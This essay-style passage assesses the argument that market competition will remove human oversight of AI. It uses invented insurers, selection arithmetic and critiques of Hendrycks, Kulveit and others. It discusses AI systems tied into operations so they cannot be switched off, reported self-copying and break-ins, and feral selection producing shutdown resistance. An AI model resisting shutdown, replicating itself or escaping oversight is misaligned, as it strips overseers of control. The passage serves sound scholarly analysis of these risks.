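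Joshua Cohen takes his other case, the rise of capitalism, from Marx. Late in life, Marx denied that every country had to pass through capitalism. In Joshua Cohen's reconstruction of the argument, English farming had reached a point where further growth required larger units of production. Because small owners held the land separately, the realistic way to combine it was to dispossess them, leaving them to work for wages. Russian villages already held land in common, so they might have moved to large-scale farming without dispossessing anyone. The needs of production would explain why farms grew larger in both countries, but only the earlier system of property would explain why England's became capitalist.

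Eighteen years after Marx's letter, Lenin described the communal peasants as capitalism's "deepest and most durable foundation". This makes the Russian alternative look less promising, but it doesn't restore G. A. Cohen's claim that the level of technology alone required capitalism. By then Russia was trading with capitalist countries, borrowing their machines and preparing for wars against them, so we cannot tell from its history what its villages would have done if left to themselves.

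## The argument that competition will remove human oversight of AI

Dafoe's idea that competition limits which institutions can last also appears in forecasts about AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) discuss it as a forerunner of their own argument that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They think these institutions have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI could remove this need. They expect that competition will meanwhile push organisations to give AI systems more authority and check them less.

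Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, insure houses and use AI to decide claims. At Alder, a clerk reads every decision before the company pays, which takes three days. Birch employs no clerks and pays within a minute. According to the displacement argument, Alder will either lose its customers to Birch or get rid of its clerks.

### The steps of the argument

The argument can be set out as follows:

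1. AI systems will eventually make many business decisions better and faster than people do.
2. People cannot check such decisions closely without slowing them down or making them worse.
3. So a company that keeps strict oversight will probably be at a serious disadvantage against companies that give it up.
4. A company at such a disadvantage loses business until it closes or gives up oversight too.
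5. No law, agreement or preference among customers will prevent this.
6. So companies that keep strict oversight will eventually disappear or stop keeping it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue directly that human oversight puts companies at a disadvantage. They expect AI to work too fast, on too large a scale and in too complex a way for people to supervise it closely. But they write only that companies with strict oversight "would likely" be at a disadvantage, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". This claim is also limited to strict oversight, and Alder might do perfectly well if its clerks read one decision in fifty. They are less cautious in their summary, where they write that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced".

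Showing that a company is at a disadvantage is not enough to show that it will close or give in. Weak companies often survive for years because they are large or lucky, or because their rivals are no better. The phrase "those who resist" is also unclear. Kulveit and colleagues are writing about decision-makers at all levels, so Alder's board could fulfil the prediction by replacing a cautious manager with a bolder one, while the company itself survived.

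Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, tells a story in which oversight disappears gradually. At first, people check the AI's work carefully. After finding nothing to correct for months or years, companies remove the checks "in the name of efficiency". Their instructions also get vaguer. A company that used to describe each advertisement in detail now asks only for a new campaign, and it may let the AI use its bank account and hire staff. Hendrycks writes that companies and countries that resist the trend "will simply be outcompeted".

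Hendrycks calls this story speculative and far from certain, and he accepts that unprecedented global co-ordination could prevent the competition behind it. Part of the story doesn't depend on competition. If Alder's clerks have found no mistakes for two years, the company has a reason to let them go and save their wages, even if it is the only insurer in the country.

### Three claims about what competition does

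Writers who say that competition will remove oversight may mean any of three things, which differ in what changes and why:

| Claim | What competition selects | Relevant trait | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that keep oversight fail | Companies | Whether people check the AI's decisions | Selection |
| Managers drop oversight because they expect to fail otherwise | Nothing, because existing companies change | Whether people check the AI's decisions | Intention, which produces adaptation within units |
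| AI systems that need less supervision leave more copies | AI systems, including their instructions and software | How much supervision the system needs | Selection, usually through what buyers intend |

If companies that keep oversight fail, oversight becomes rarer even if nobody changes their mind. Alder's managers could keep believing that their clerks were worth having until the company closed, as its customers moved to Birch. This is selection between firms, the first term of the Price equation, and it would stop if every insurer dismissed its clerks in the same month.

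Alder's managers might instead read about Birch and dismiss the clerks to save the company. In Cohen's terms, this is a purposive elaboration. If the managers are wrong about the disadvantage, oversight will disappear from a company that could have kept it and prospered.

Such a mistake may be hard to undo. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when companies expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to train people to do it. If Alder plans to dismiss its clerks in three years, it will probably stop taking on trainees now. If the managers then change their minds, the company may have nobody who knows how to check a claim.

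Oversight can also shrink without any company failing or any manager deciding to reduce it. Suppose that Alder's clerks read only the claims that the AI marks as doubtful. Each year the company replaces its system with whichever new one marks the fewest claims. The rule stays the same, but after five years the clerks have almost nothing to read, because selection has favored systems that mark fewer claims.

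A system may need less supervision because it makes fewer mistakes, in which case Alder has lost little. But it may also mark fewer claims because it fails to recognise the doubtful ones. Unless someone at Alder checks a sample of unmarked claims, the company will be as satisfied with the second kind of system as with the first.

### Lewontin's conditions

To show that AI systems will undergo natural selection, Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970:

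- Variation: individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Inheritance: later individuals tend to resemble the earlier ones they come from. (Hendrycks calls this retention.)
- Differential success: some variants survive and multiply more than others. (Hendrycks calls this differential fitness.)

The conditions don't mention genes, so they can apply to anything that people copy. Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because a bank, an army and a hospital will each want something different. Systems can inherit traits when developers modify an earlier system, reuse its training data or imitate what it does. And some systems will spread further than others, as some web browsers did. Internet Explorer lost its users to faster rivals, and Microsoft eventually replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

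He then asks which traits would help a system to spread. Accuracy and low cost would, but some less welcome traits might too. If a company has two systems that work equally well, it may be able to switch one off in a moment, while the other is so closely tied to its payroll and orders that switching it off would stop the business for a week. The company is much more likely to discard the first. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" also has more options than one that must never break it, and may earn more for its owner.

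Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system has intentions. He also thinks that, over the history of AI, developers have given up control for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its makers could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero mastered several games by playing against itself, but people found it much harder to see why it chose a move.

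Lewontin's conditions support only part of this argument. They imply that traits that help a system leave copies will become more common, but they don't specify which traits those are. That depends on what determines whether a system gets copied, which for now is mostly people's decisions.

### Breeding and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. Spaniel breeding also meets them, because the conditions don't specify where new variants come from or who or what chooses among them. They argue that Hendrycks uses this broad definition to show that natural selection will apply to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

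They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In typical biological evolution, changes are small and accidental, and offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents. AI engineers, by contrast, often make large changes on purpose, and companies borrow ideas from one another, so it is hard to say which system descends from which. Most importantly, engineers have some idea of what a change will do, and people decide which systems to release and which to abandon.

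The difference matters because breeders can favour the opposite of what blind selection favours. A wild animal that defends its food and fights off threats may leave more young, but a dog that bites its owner's children is likely to be put down before it can breed. After many generations of such selection, many breeds are meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think developers will similarly try to weed out AI systems that deceive people or seek power, which would give docile systems an advantage.

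Hendrycks could answer that a clever system would hide its selfishness from whoever was selecting. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system that understood its situation might do that. But it would have to be selfish already, so the answer doesn't explain how selection made it selfish. For selection to make systems selfish, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers noticing and responding. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this.

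They also deny that market competition necessarily makes a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem unsafe and partly because governments regulate the industry. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures it exposed led to expensive settlements and helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

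Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that its makers understand it less well, so regulators may find it harder to control. But a lack of understanding doesn't make selection blind. People bred obedient dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about DNA, although breeders sometimes get results they didn't intend, such as poisonous potatoes.

Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domestication makes AI safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money. Such systems would be like domestic animals that had gone feral. Blind selection could then produce systems that resist being switched off, which they consider a grave danger.

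Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that ecosystem scenarios are further away than they suggest. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have broken into other computers to do so, though they add that this copying did not itself result from evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but think regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has moved from one kind of scenario to the other.

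### What buyers select for

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not make AI selfish. Even if they are right, the displacement argument could still hold for oversight. A perfectly obedient AI can still cost less to run without a clerk to check its work, and its owner may stop watching it because it is obedient. Kulveit and colleagues likewise think that people could lose control of the economy even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly.

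The breeding analogy may even help the displacement argument, because the breeders include the companies that buy AI. Boudry and Friederich mention that Darwin recognised an intermediate case, unconscious selection. A shepherd who always keeps the puppies of his least troublesome dog may change the breed without planning to. Alder does the same when it picks the system that interrupts its clerks least. If Birch is taking its customers, Alder has even more reason to pick that system, even if its managers would prefer that every insurer checked its claims.

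Müller and his co-authors add that the analogy with farm animals may not hold. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that farmers have selected for traits that leave their control of the animals intact. A cow that gives more milk, for example, is no harder to control. But people will probably select AI for its cognitive capacity, which may itself make it harder to control. People selecting an AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and Müller and his co-authors point out that behavioural tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

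*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how selecting for one trait can change another. The experimenters gave arithmetic problems to groups of twenty AI agents that ran on the same language model and differed only in their standing instructions. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new agent and gave it a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents.

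In one market, an agent paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but an agent paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. An agent that wrote 300 tokens to work out a sum lost 200 units overall and would soon be bankrupt. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent.

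The agents never learned how the market paid them, so none of them could have planned this. In a third set of groups, where the experimenters removed agents at random, accuracy tended to rise, so random rewording does not explain the result either. Accuracy fell in the market that charged for tokens because the model needs to write out its working to get these sums right, and the market charged agents for doing so.

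The market also removed explanations that a supervisor would want. Some of the instructions that spread there told the agent to give "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation", so anyone checking its answers would have had to redo the sums from the beginning. The cheapest agents were harder to supervise, although nobody had set out to make them so.

Few real buyers would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten, and Pilgrim and colleagues agree that poor agents are less likely to succeed where someone checks their work. Their experiment also used only one model, one type of task and a market they had designed. It shows that selection can remove a trait that nobody meant to remove, but not how often real buyers' choices have this effect.

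That probably depends on who suffers from a mistake and whether they can see it. Airline passengers care about crashes and hear about them. When an insurer's AI wrongly refuses a claim, the householder bears the loss and may never learn that the refusal was a mistake, while the insurer that chose the AI saves money. Competition favours what is profitable for the company, as it did with the dye works that dumped their waste in the river.

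### Conflict, law and co-ordination

Householders can also complain, sue or vote for a party that promises to regulate insurers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out such reactions. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of human influence leads to further losses, but omit the opposing feedback that arises when people resist those losses. As a result, he says, the society in their scenario slides towards catastrophe without any meaningful opposition.

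Jedlička gives several reasons to expect opposition. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. He acknowledges that those revolts had little lasting effect, but many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Film and television writers have already bargained for rules about the use of AI. Countries also have different laws and traditions. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and the Chinese government closely controls its companies, so Jedlička doubts that oversight would disappear everywhere in the same way.

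A law can remove the disadvantage on which the displacement argument depends. If every insurer has to employ clerks, Birch cannot gain on Alder by dismissing its own. The Ten Hours Act similarly limited how far British mill owners could undercut one another by working people longer. Both insurers might even welcome such a law if each wanted to keep its clerks and feared only that the other would dismiss its own.

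Kulveit and colleagues do discuss law, proposing rules that would require human oversight of critical decisions. They also propose taxes on AI revenues and cultural norms against overly autonomous AI, and they recognise that societies slowly learn to protect themselves against new technologies, as people did with spam and online propaganda. So Jedlička goes too far when he says that the feedback they describe is exclusively reinforcing. But he is right that they present legal limits mainly as something people ought to adopt, and say little about how the loss of oversight might lead people to demand them.

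They also explain why they expect such limits to be only stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, for instance by keeping a clerk who approves every decision without reading it. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend some of the money on changing the law and public opinion. And if only some countries give up the profits of unsupervised AI, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries whose people have the least control. The rules would therefore work only if countries co-ordinated under increasing pressure.

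These are good reasons to expect constant pressure on the rules, but they don't show that the rules will fail. Companies also evade taxes and lobby against them, yet governments still collect a great deal. The threat from less careful countries may take a long time to have any effect, because competition between societies selects slowly and unreliably. But a government that fears falling behind could abandon its rules much sooner.

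Kulveit and colleagues see a further danger in relying on the state. If a government lives on taxes from AI companies and no longer needs its citizens' work, it has less reason to listen to them. It could also use AI to predict protests and stop them before they grow. Jedlička thinks this treats conflict as a side issue, but the two accounts may concern different periods. A government can ignore its citizens in this way only after AI has replaced a large share of its workers, police and soldiers. Jedlička expects resistance to begin earlier, because people respond to what they believe is coming. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when these responses become strong enough to redirect the development of AI, possibly before the technology reaches any dramatic threshold.

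He does not predict that the resistance will win. A government might crush it and emerge stronger, or the gradual scenario might unfold for years before a revolt interrupted it. His argument therefore weakens the claim that nothing will stop competition from removing oversight, but it does not show that resistance or anything else will stop it.

Jedlička also recalls Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a sound bank fails because its depositors believe it will and withdraw their money. Belief in the displacement argument could make it true in the same way. If enough insurers dismiss their clerks because they expect to lose customers otherwise, householders will get used to being paid within a minute, and a company that takes three days may then lose their business. But if voters who believe the argument respond by demanding a law that requires clerks, their belief will help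 to make it false.

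## What the displacement argument must show

If Alder dismisses its clerks next year, the cause may be competition from Birch, but it may also be a rise in clerks' wages, a drop in the AI's mistakes, or a new manager who dislikes paperwork. Anyone who predicts that competition will remove oversight needs a way to tell these causes apart.

Cohen and Elster argued about how to do this for laws, religions and factories. Neither of them drew up requirements for a forecast about AI, so the list below is a synthesis. It takes what they and their critics demanded of functional explanations and applies it to the displacement argument. Someone who makes that argument should:

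1. Say which kind of oversight will disappear, and where.
2. Name the units that compete, and show that they differ in whether they have this oversight.
3. Show that oversight lowers a unit's chance of surviving or growing, even after counting the failures it prevents.
4. Show that units keep their practice from one year to the next, or that others copy it.
5. Show that the process works faster than law, insurance and customers respond to it.
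6. Rule out other causes, such as ordinary cost-cutting or more reliable AI.
7. Say in advance what would prove the forecast wrong.

We have little reason to rely on a forecast until someone meets most of these demands. It can still come true if nobody does, just as Cohen's child was right about the match without having heard of oxygen.

### Which oversight, and among whom

Alder could have a clerk read every decision before the company pays, which takes three days. It could have a clerk read one decision in fifty after payment, which delays nobody. Or it could give one manager the power to switch the system off, which costs almost nothing until she uses it. Competition might eliminate the three-day check within a few years without eliminating the sampling or the off switch. So customers' refusal to wait three days is not evidence that people will lose the power to stop an AI system.

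A company can also lose oversight while keeping its clerks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design. Reviewers must know that they may overrule the system, be trained on cases where it is wrong, and see how confident it is when they make the decision. Overruling it must not harm their careers, as it might if managers judge them by how many cases they finish. The work also describes an experiment in which people saw a risk score before making a decision. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them, because people anchored on the number.

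Cohen distinguishes between a legal right and effective power. A clerk who is allowed to refuse any claim but has only twenty seconds to read it has the right without the power. If oversight means effective power, counting clerks will not show whether oversight is disappearing.

The units might be companies, managers' policies or AI systems, depending on the version of the argument, but they have to differ. Suppose every insurer in a country rents its claims system from the same supplier, and the supplier decides which claims a clerk sees. The supplier could then remove oversight from the whole industry at once by changing a setting. Competition between insurers would not have caused this, though competition between suppliers might have.

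### Whether oversight costs more than it saves

Birch saves money on clerks' wages and wins customers by paying within a minute. It also pays some false claims that a clerk would have caught and refuses some honest ones, which may lead to lawsuits. Dropping oversight helps Birch grow only if these gains exceed the losses.

To see how much the difference matters, suppose insurers with oversight have 90 per cent of the trade. The odds of oversight (its share divided by the share without it) are then 90/10, or 9. Let s be the yearly disadvantage of keeping oversight, so competition multiplies the odds by (1 − s) each year. If s is 0.10, the odds fall to 8.1 after one year and 7.29 after two. When the odds reach 1, insurers with oversight have half the trade.

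| Yearly disadvantage (s) | Years to fall from 90% to 50% | Years to fall from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 109 | 218 |
| 0.10 | 21 | 42 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 12 |

A disadvantage of 2 per cent would worry any manager, but it would take more than a century to cut the odds of oversight to about a tenth. For oversight to mostly disappear within ten years, the disadvantage would have to be 30 per cent or more, or some process besides the growth and decline of companies would have to be at work.

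Suppose, for simplicity, that a company grows 1 per cent faster for every 1 per cent of its revenue that it saves. Then s equals the saving from dropping oversight minus the expected cost of the failures that oversight would have prevented. Birch saves 3 per cent of its revenue each year by having no clerks. But each year its AI has a 1 per cent chance of making an enormous mistake, such as approving thousands of forged claims, that loses the company four years' revenue. The expected cost is 1 per cent of 400 per cent, or 4 per cent of a year's revenue. So s is 0.03 − 0.04, or −0.01, and competition now spreads oversight, though it takes about 75 years to go from 90 to 95 per cent of the trade.

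The sign of s depends on how likely the disaster is, which is hard to find out. If the yearly chance were 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the expected cost would be 2 per cent, s would be 0.01, and oversight would decline. A hundred unsupervised insurers would have, on average, one disaster a year at the higher rate and one every two years at the lower rate. Telling these rates apart would take many years of records, and by then the insurers would be using different AI.

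### When others bear the losses

The calculation assumes that Birch can pay the full cost of its mistake. Suppose its assets are worth only one year's revenue. When the disaster comes, Birch loses them and closes, and its customers and creditors bear the other three years' worth of losses. The expected cost to Birch is now 1 per cent of revenue a year, so s is 0.02 and oversight declines as in the first row of the table. The disaster is as likely and as costly as before, but competition can do no more to a company than close it, so any harm beyond that has no effect on which companies grow.

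If the losses fall entirely on other people, s is the full 0.03 and the share of the trade that keeps oversight falls to half in about 72 years. This could happen if the AI's mistakes were mostly wrongful refusals that householders never discovered. Dropping oversight would then spread as dumping did among the dye works.

Compulsory insurance could reverse this. If the law made Birch insure against the whole loss, the premium would be at least 4 per cent of its revenue, which is more than it saves on clerks. Birch would also have to pay every year for a disaster that happens once a century. But this works only if the insurer can estimate the risk, and it would face the same shortage of records as everyone else.

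### When companies imitate one another

Managers can remove oversight before competition closes their companies. If one in ten of the insurers that still have clerks dismisses them each year, the share of insurers with oversight falls from 90 to 50 per cent in under six years. No insurer has to go out of business, and s can be zero or even negative. This change within companies is the second term of the Price equation, and it can be much faster than selection between them.

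Imitation can also spread a mistake. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1 per cent, about nine in ten of the companies that drop oversight will avoid disaster for their first ten years, and will save 3 per cent of revenue every year. A manager who studies successful rivals will mostly see these companies. Elster's argument against Marxist appeals to the long run applies to human oversight too, because the company pays wages every month to prevent something that may not happen for decades.

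Managers also copy caution, so one well-publicised disaster could persuade a whole trade to hire clerks again, including companies whose own systems worked well. If imitation is the main process, then, a forecast has to account for what managers notice, which s alone does not capture.

Elster's *Explaining Social Behavior* describes another kind of company, which keeps its routines as long as its profits are satisfactory. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing". When profits fall too low, such a company looks for new routines, but it mostly tries small changes because large ones are expensive and harder to think of. If Alder is like this, it will keep its clerks through good years even if dismissing them would raise its profits. When it loses enough customers to Birch that its profits fall too low, it will probably start by letting small claims through unread. If that restores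 its profits, it will stop there, and its clerks will go on reading the large claims.

### Law, customers and the speed of change

Elster writes that the usefulness of selection models depends on how quickly inefficient firms disappear compared with how quickly their environment changes. He doubts that selection explains much about firms today, because their environment changes so fast and large firms may use political influence to shape the conditions they compete under.

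His doubt applies even more to AI. If s is 0.10, oversight takes 21 years to fall to half the trade, and insurers would replace their systems many times in that period. Each new system might make clerks more of a burden or more of an asset. AI might make the disadvantage grow steadily, but then the forecast depends on a claim about future AI as well as on competition.

The legal protection for human oversight could also weaken without anyone repealing it. A company's directors have a legal duty to look after its interests. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) cites the view that a board which delegates decisions to AI must keep some discretion to overrule it. But it also suggests that if AI tools became truly independent and better than human tax specialists, directors could probably do their duty without paying a person to check the tools. The paper concludes that whether a company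 can operate competitively with no human oversight is a question of technical feasibility, and that from this perspective the erosion of oversight is only a matter of time.

That conclusion does not follow from feasibility alone. Feasibility would show that Birch can survive without clerks, but the displacement argument also requires that Alder cannot survive if it keeps them. Legislators can make clerks compulsory even when a company could do without them. The paper notes that some commentators instead want the law to remove people from certain decisions, because they think human oversight causes more problems than it solves. If a legislature agreed, the law would remove oversight from those decisions regardless of competition.

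Customers can protect oversight in part of an industry. Suppose one householder in ten will pay a little more for an insurer where a person reads the claim. While most insurers employ clerks to do this, none can charge extra for it. Once only a tenth of the industry employs them, those insurers can charge more, and their competitive disadvantage may disappear. Oversight would then settle at about 10 per cent of the industry instead of falling to zero.

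### Excluding other causes

Elster recommends testing an explanation by looking for facts that it predicts and its strongest rivals do not. His example is the apparent increase in standing ovations on Broadway. One explanation is that tickets have become so expensive that people applaud to convince themselves the show was worth it. If so, there should be fewer ovations when companies have bought many of the seats and given them to employees. Another explanation is that audiences may now include more unsophisticated visitors from out of town. If so, out-of-town performances should already have had frequent ovations twenty years ago.

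We can test the displacement argument in similar ways. Suppose Alder sells the same policies in two regions, and Birch sells in only one of them. If competition is the cause, Alder should dismiss its clerks earlier in the region where it faces Birch. If it dismisses them in both regions at once, it may just want to save their wages. And if a water company with no competitors stops checking its AI's decisions as soon as the insurers do, competition cannot be its main reason, and may not be theirs.

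Better AI is a harder rival explanation to rule out, because it may reduce oversight with or without competition. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) considers the view that oversight will become obsolete as developers get better at making AI do what people want, and replies that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. It adds that if people who rely on AI become worse judges of it, training AI on their ratings may reinforce the answers that make them worse judges. Oversight could then decline because users trust the AI more, even though it had not become more reliable. To distinguish greater trust from greater reliability, someone would have to measure the AI's errors without relying on its users' opinions.

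Oversight may also fail because there is too much to oversee. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation. AI agents produce more work than people can review. Reviewers come to trust the output too much, or tire of repeated requests for approval, and end up approving by reflex. Eventually they may lose the skills to review the work properly. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

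Competition could have caused the saturation, if Alder gave each clerk more claims to keep up with Birch. But a monopoly with a large backlog could overload its clerks too. Comparing the number of claims per clerk at companies with and without rivals would be better evidence than the clerks' tiredness.

### What Cohen would relax and Elster would not

Cohen would have accepted that the advantage of dropping oversight explains its disappearance if, across a suitable variety of trades, companies dropped it where doing so would give them an advantage and kept it where it would not. He would also have wanted evidence that the advantage was real, and tests for a third factor such as cheaper or more reliable AI. He would not have required anyone to show how the advantage leads companies to drop oversight, whether through bankruptcies, imitation or managers' plans.

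Elster would insist on the missing steps, and in *Explaining Social Behavior* he recommends treating a functional explanation without them as if it were invalid. For Alder, he would want it shown that customers left because of the three-day wait, that the managers knew or the company shrank, and that the clerks lost their jobs as a result. He would also ask for evidence of each step from the company itself.

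Cohen's more lenient standard does not help the displacement argument much at present, because it requires many cases to compare and there are few of unsupervised AI. Older machines might supply some. Most passenger lifts once had attendants and now have none, while airliners still carry pilots although autopilots do much of the flying. But people can usually tell when a lift has gone wrong and are less likely to notice when an insurer makes a wrong decision, so the comparison may not hold for the cases that matter most.

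### A possible mechanism is not yet a forecast

Most of what the displacement argument predicts has not happened yet. Describing how Birch could drive Alder to dismiss its clerks shows that competition could remove oversight, but not that it will.

Elster also distinguishes explanation from storytelling. A story describes how something might have happened. It can be a useful first step because it suggests what to look for, but it does harm if people mistake it for an explanation. This mistake is easier to make with a forecast because there is no outcome yet to check the story against.

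Alder's response to Birch may be as hard to predict as whether an alcoholic's child will drink. Alder might copy Birch and dismiss its clerks, or it might advertise that a person reads every claim. To forecast Alder's response, we need to know which is more likely, and describing how Alder might copy Birch doesn't tell us that.

Prediction is sometimes easier than explanation, though. When the price of something goes up, people generally buy less of it because they can afford less, whether they calculate carefully, act from habit or choose at random. If AI becomes so fast that human checking is relatively expensive, we can predict that companies will probably buy less checking without knowing how each manager decides. But Elster calls the law of demand a weak law because it gives the direction of a change and not its size. We cannot infer from it whether companies will cut their checking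 by a tenth or stop it altogether, and the displacement argument holds only if they come close to stopping.

Some versions of the argument also treat the outcome as inevitable. Elster discusses Alexis de Tocqueville's similar claim that the French Revolution was bound to happen. On Elster's reading, this probably meant that many different events could have set it off and that one of them was almost certain to occur. Tocqueville also seems to have thought that nobody could have prevented it after about 1770. Elster replies that such claims are very hard to establish without hindsight. They are more credible when similar events happen independently at about the same time, as with simultaneous scientific discoveries. If insurers, hospitals and banks in countries with different laws all gave up the same kind of oversight without copying one another, that would be much better evidence of a common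 pressure than if a hundred insurers in one city did so.

The forecast that oversight will disappear could be correct even if competition is not the cause, just as a doctor who predicts that a sick man will die within a year is right if the man dies in a car crash. The cause still matters to anyone who wants to keep oversight. An agreement among rivals might save oversight if rivalry is removing it, but managers who are simply cutting costs would break such an agreement or never want one.

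A testable forecast would name a trade, a kind of oversight and a date. For example, someone might predict that within eight years, in countries that allow automatic payment, fewer than one in ten home insurers will have a person read claims before paying them. If half still did, the prediction would be false. To test the claim about competition, we would also check whether insurers without human review had grown faster than similar insurers with it. Evidence against the argument would also include insurers dropping their clerks, rehiring them after a scandal and then keeping them for years, since this would show that oversight can recover and last. Someone who predicts only that oversight will go "eventually" avoids these tests, much as Marxists avoided tests of their functional explanations by looking further ahead for a benefit.

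### A model of delegation and verification

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models individuals who decide how carefully to check an AI's answers. Some work through the reasoning themselves, some develop the answer together with the AI, some audit answers before using them, some check only when the stakes are high, and some accept nearly everything. People change their approach as they come to trust the AI, notice errors or get tired of checking.

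Hila treats the choice as a Prisoner's Dilemma, like Mary's decision about the union. Each person saves effort by delegating, but if everyone delegates, errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. A formula describes how they might get stuck:

> U = P / C + r × n

U is what someone gains by delegating when n people do so. P is the quality of the result, C is the effort it takes, and r is the gain from each additional person who works the same way, for instance because colleagues expect answers at the same speed. Hila assumes P falls as n grows, at least beyond a certain point.

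In an invented example, an office has 400 people. A delegated report takes one hour, and its quality falls steadily from 7 when almost nobody else delegates to 1 when everybody does. A checked report takes four hours and always has a quality of 8. Let r be 0.01 for both methods. If everyone checks, each person gets 8/4 + 4, or 6. The first person to delegate gets about 7, so others follow. Once everyone delegates, each gets 1 + 4, or 5. They would all prefer the 6 they got when everyone checked, but anyone who goes back to checking while the others delegate gets only about 2.

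The outcome depends heavily on r. If r is zero, checking is always worth 2, and delegating is worth less than 2 once more than 333 people do it, so about 67 people keep checking. In this example, the last checkers stop only because of the advantage of working like everyone else, and Hila offers no data on how large that advantage is.

Hila also does not predict that everyone will end up delegating. A stable minority might go on checking, or organisations might impose audits and penalties that change the payoffs. These possibilities are reasonable, but the model gives no way of telling which is likeliest, so it is compatible with almost any outcome for oversight. It also contains no selection between companies, because people change their habits but no company goes out of business.

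### A model of rules in competing firms

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré 2025) comes closer to the case of Alder and Birch, because the competing units are the sets of rules that companies follow. The fitness of a set of rules is V = f − c, where f measures how well the people and AI systems perform under the rules, including how well they work together, and c is what the rules cost to run. Harré explicitly counts human oversight among those costs. The share of companies using a set of rules grows in proportion to how far its V exceeds the average.

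With only two sets of rules and constant V values, this gives almost the same results as the earlier table. If V is 0.02 higher for the rules without oversight, the share with oversight takes about 110 years to fall from 90 to 50 per cent.

The model does not determine which rules have the higher V. Suppose clerks raise an insurer's performance from 10 to 12. If they cost 1, the insurer's V is 11, above the 10 it would have without them, and oversight spreads. If they cost 3, V is 9 and oversight declines. Harré expects competition to eliminate rules with excessive administrative costs, but to spread rules that help people and AI work well together if they are worth their cost. So the model supports the displacement argument only with added evidence that oversight costs more than it contributes.

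Harré also assumes that better rules spread. Harré warns in an appendix that performance and fitness can diverge, because a mediocre group may expand through institutional advantages while a better one does not. But the equation for V calculates fitness only from performance and cost, so it omits those advantages. It also omits harm to people outside the company, unless that harm affects performance or costs.

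One of Harré's cases shows why it matters which process is at work. An automated scheduling system at Amazon gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart, which led to absences, safety incidents and protests. Harré says the company eventually abandoned the system and counts this as selection against bad rules. But Amazon changed its own practice after its workers objected, rather than losing out to a company with better schedules. This is closer to the resistance Jedlička describes than to displacement by a rival.

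| Demand | Hila | Harré |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of oversight | Users checking AI answers | Human monitoring, as one of several costs |
| Competing units | None; individual users change their habits | Companies' sets of rules |
| Net disadvantage | Follows from assumed payoffs | Could be positive or negative |
| Persistence or copying | Habit and the influence of other users | An assumption that fitter rules spread |
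| Speed compared with law and customers | No estimate | No estimate |
| Other causes | Several, without a way to separate them | No test to exclude them |
| What would refute it | No stated test | No stated test |

Both models are closer to what Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call isolated causal mechanisms than to histories of selection. Harré's model would be easier to turn into a forecast because researchers could try to measure V, though Harré leaves much of the measurement problem to future work. Researchers would need companies that differ in oversight and little else. They would also need enough years of records to include the rare disasters, since figures from a few good years would include the clerks' wages but not most of what the clerks prevented.

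## Evidence on whether competition is removing oversight

The companies that develop AI are a good place to look for the effects the displacement argument predicts. They have the most capable systems, use them in their own work, and compete fiercely, so if competition removes oversight quickly anywhere, it should do so there.

### Checking code at Google

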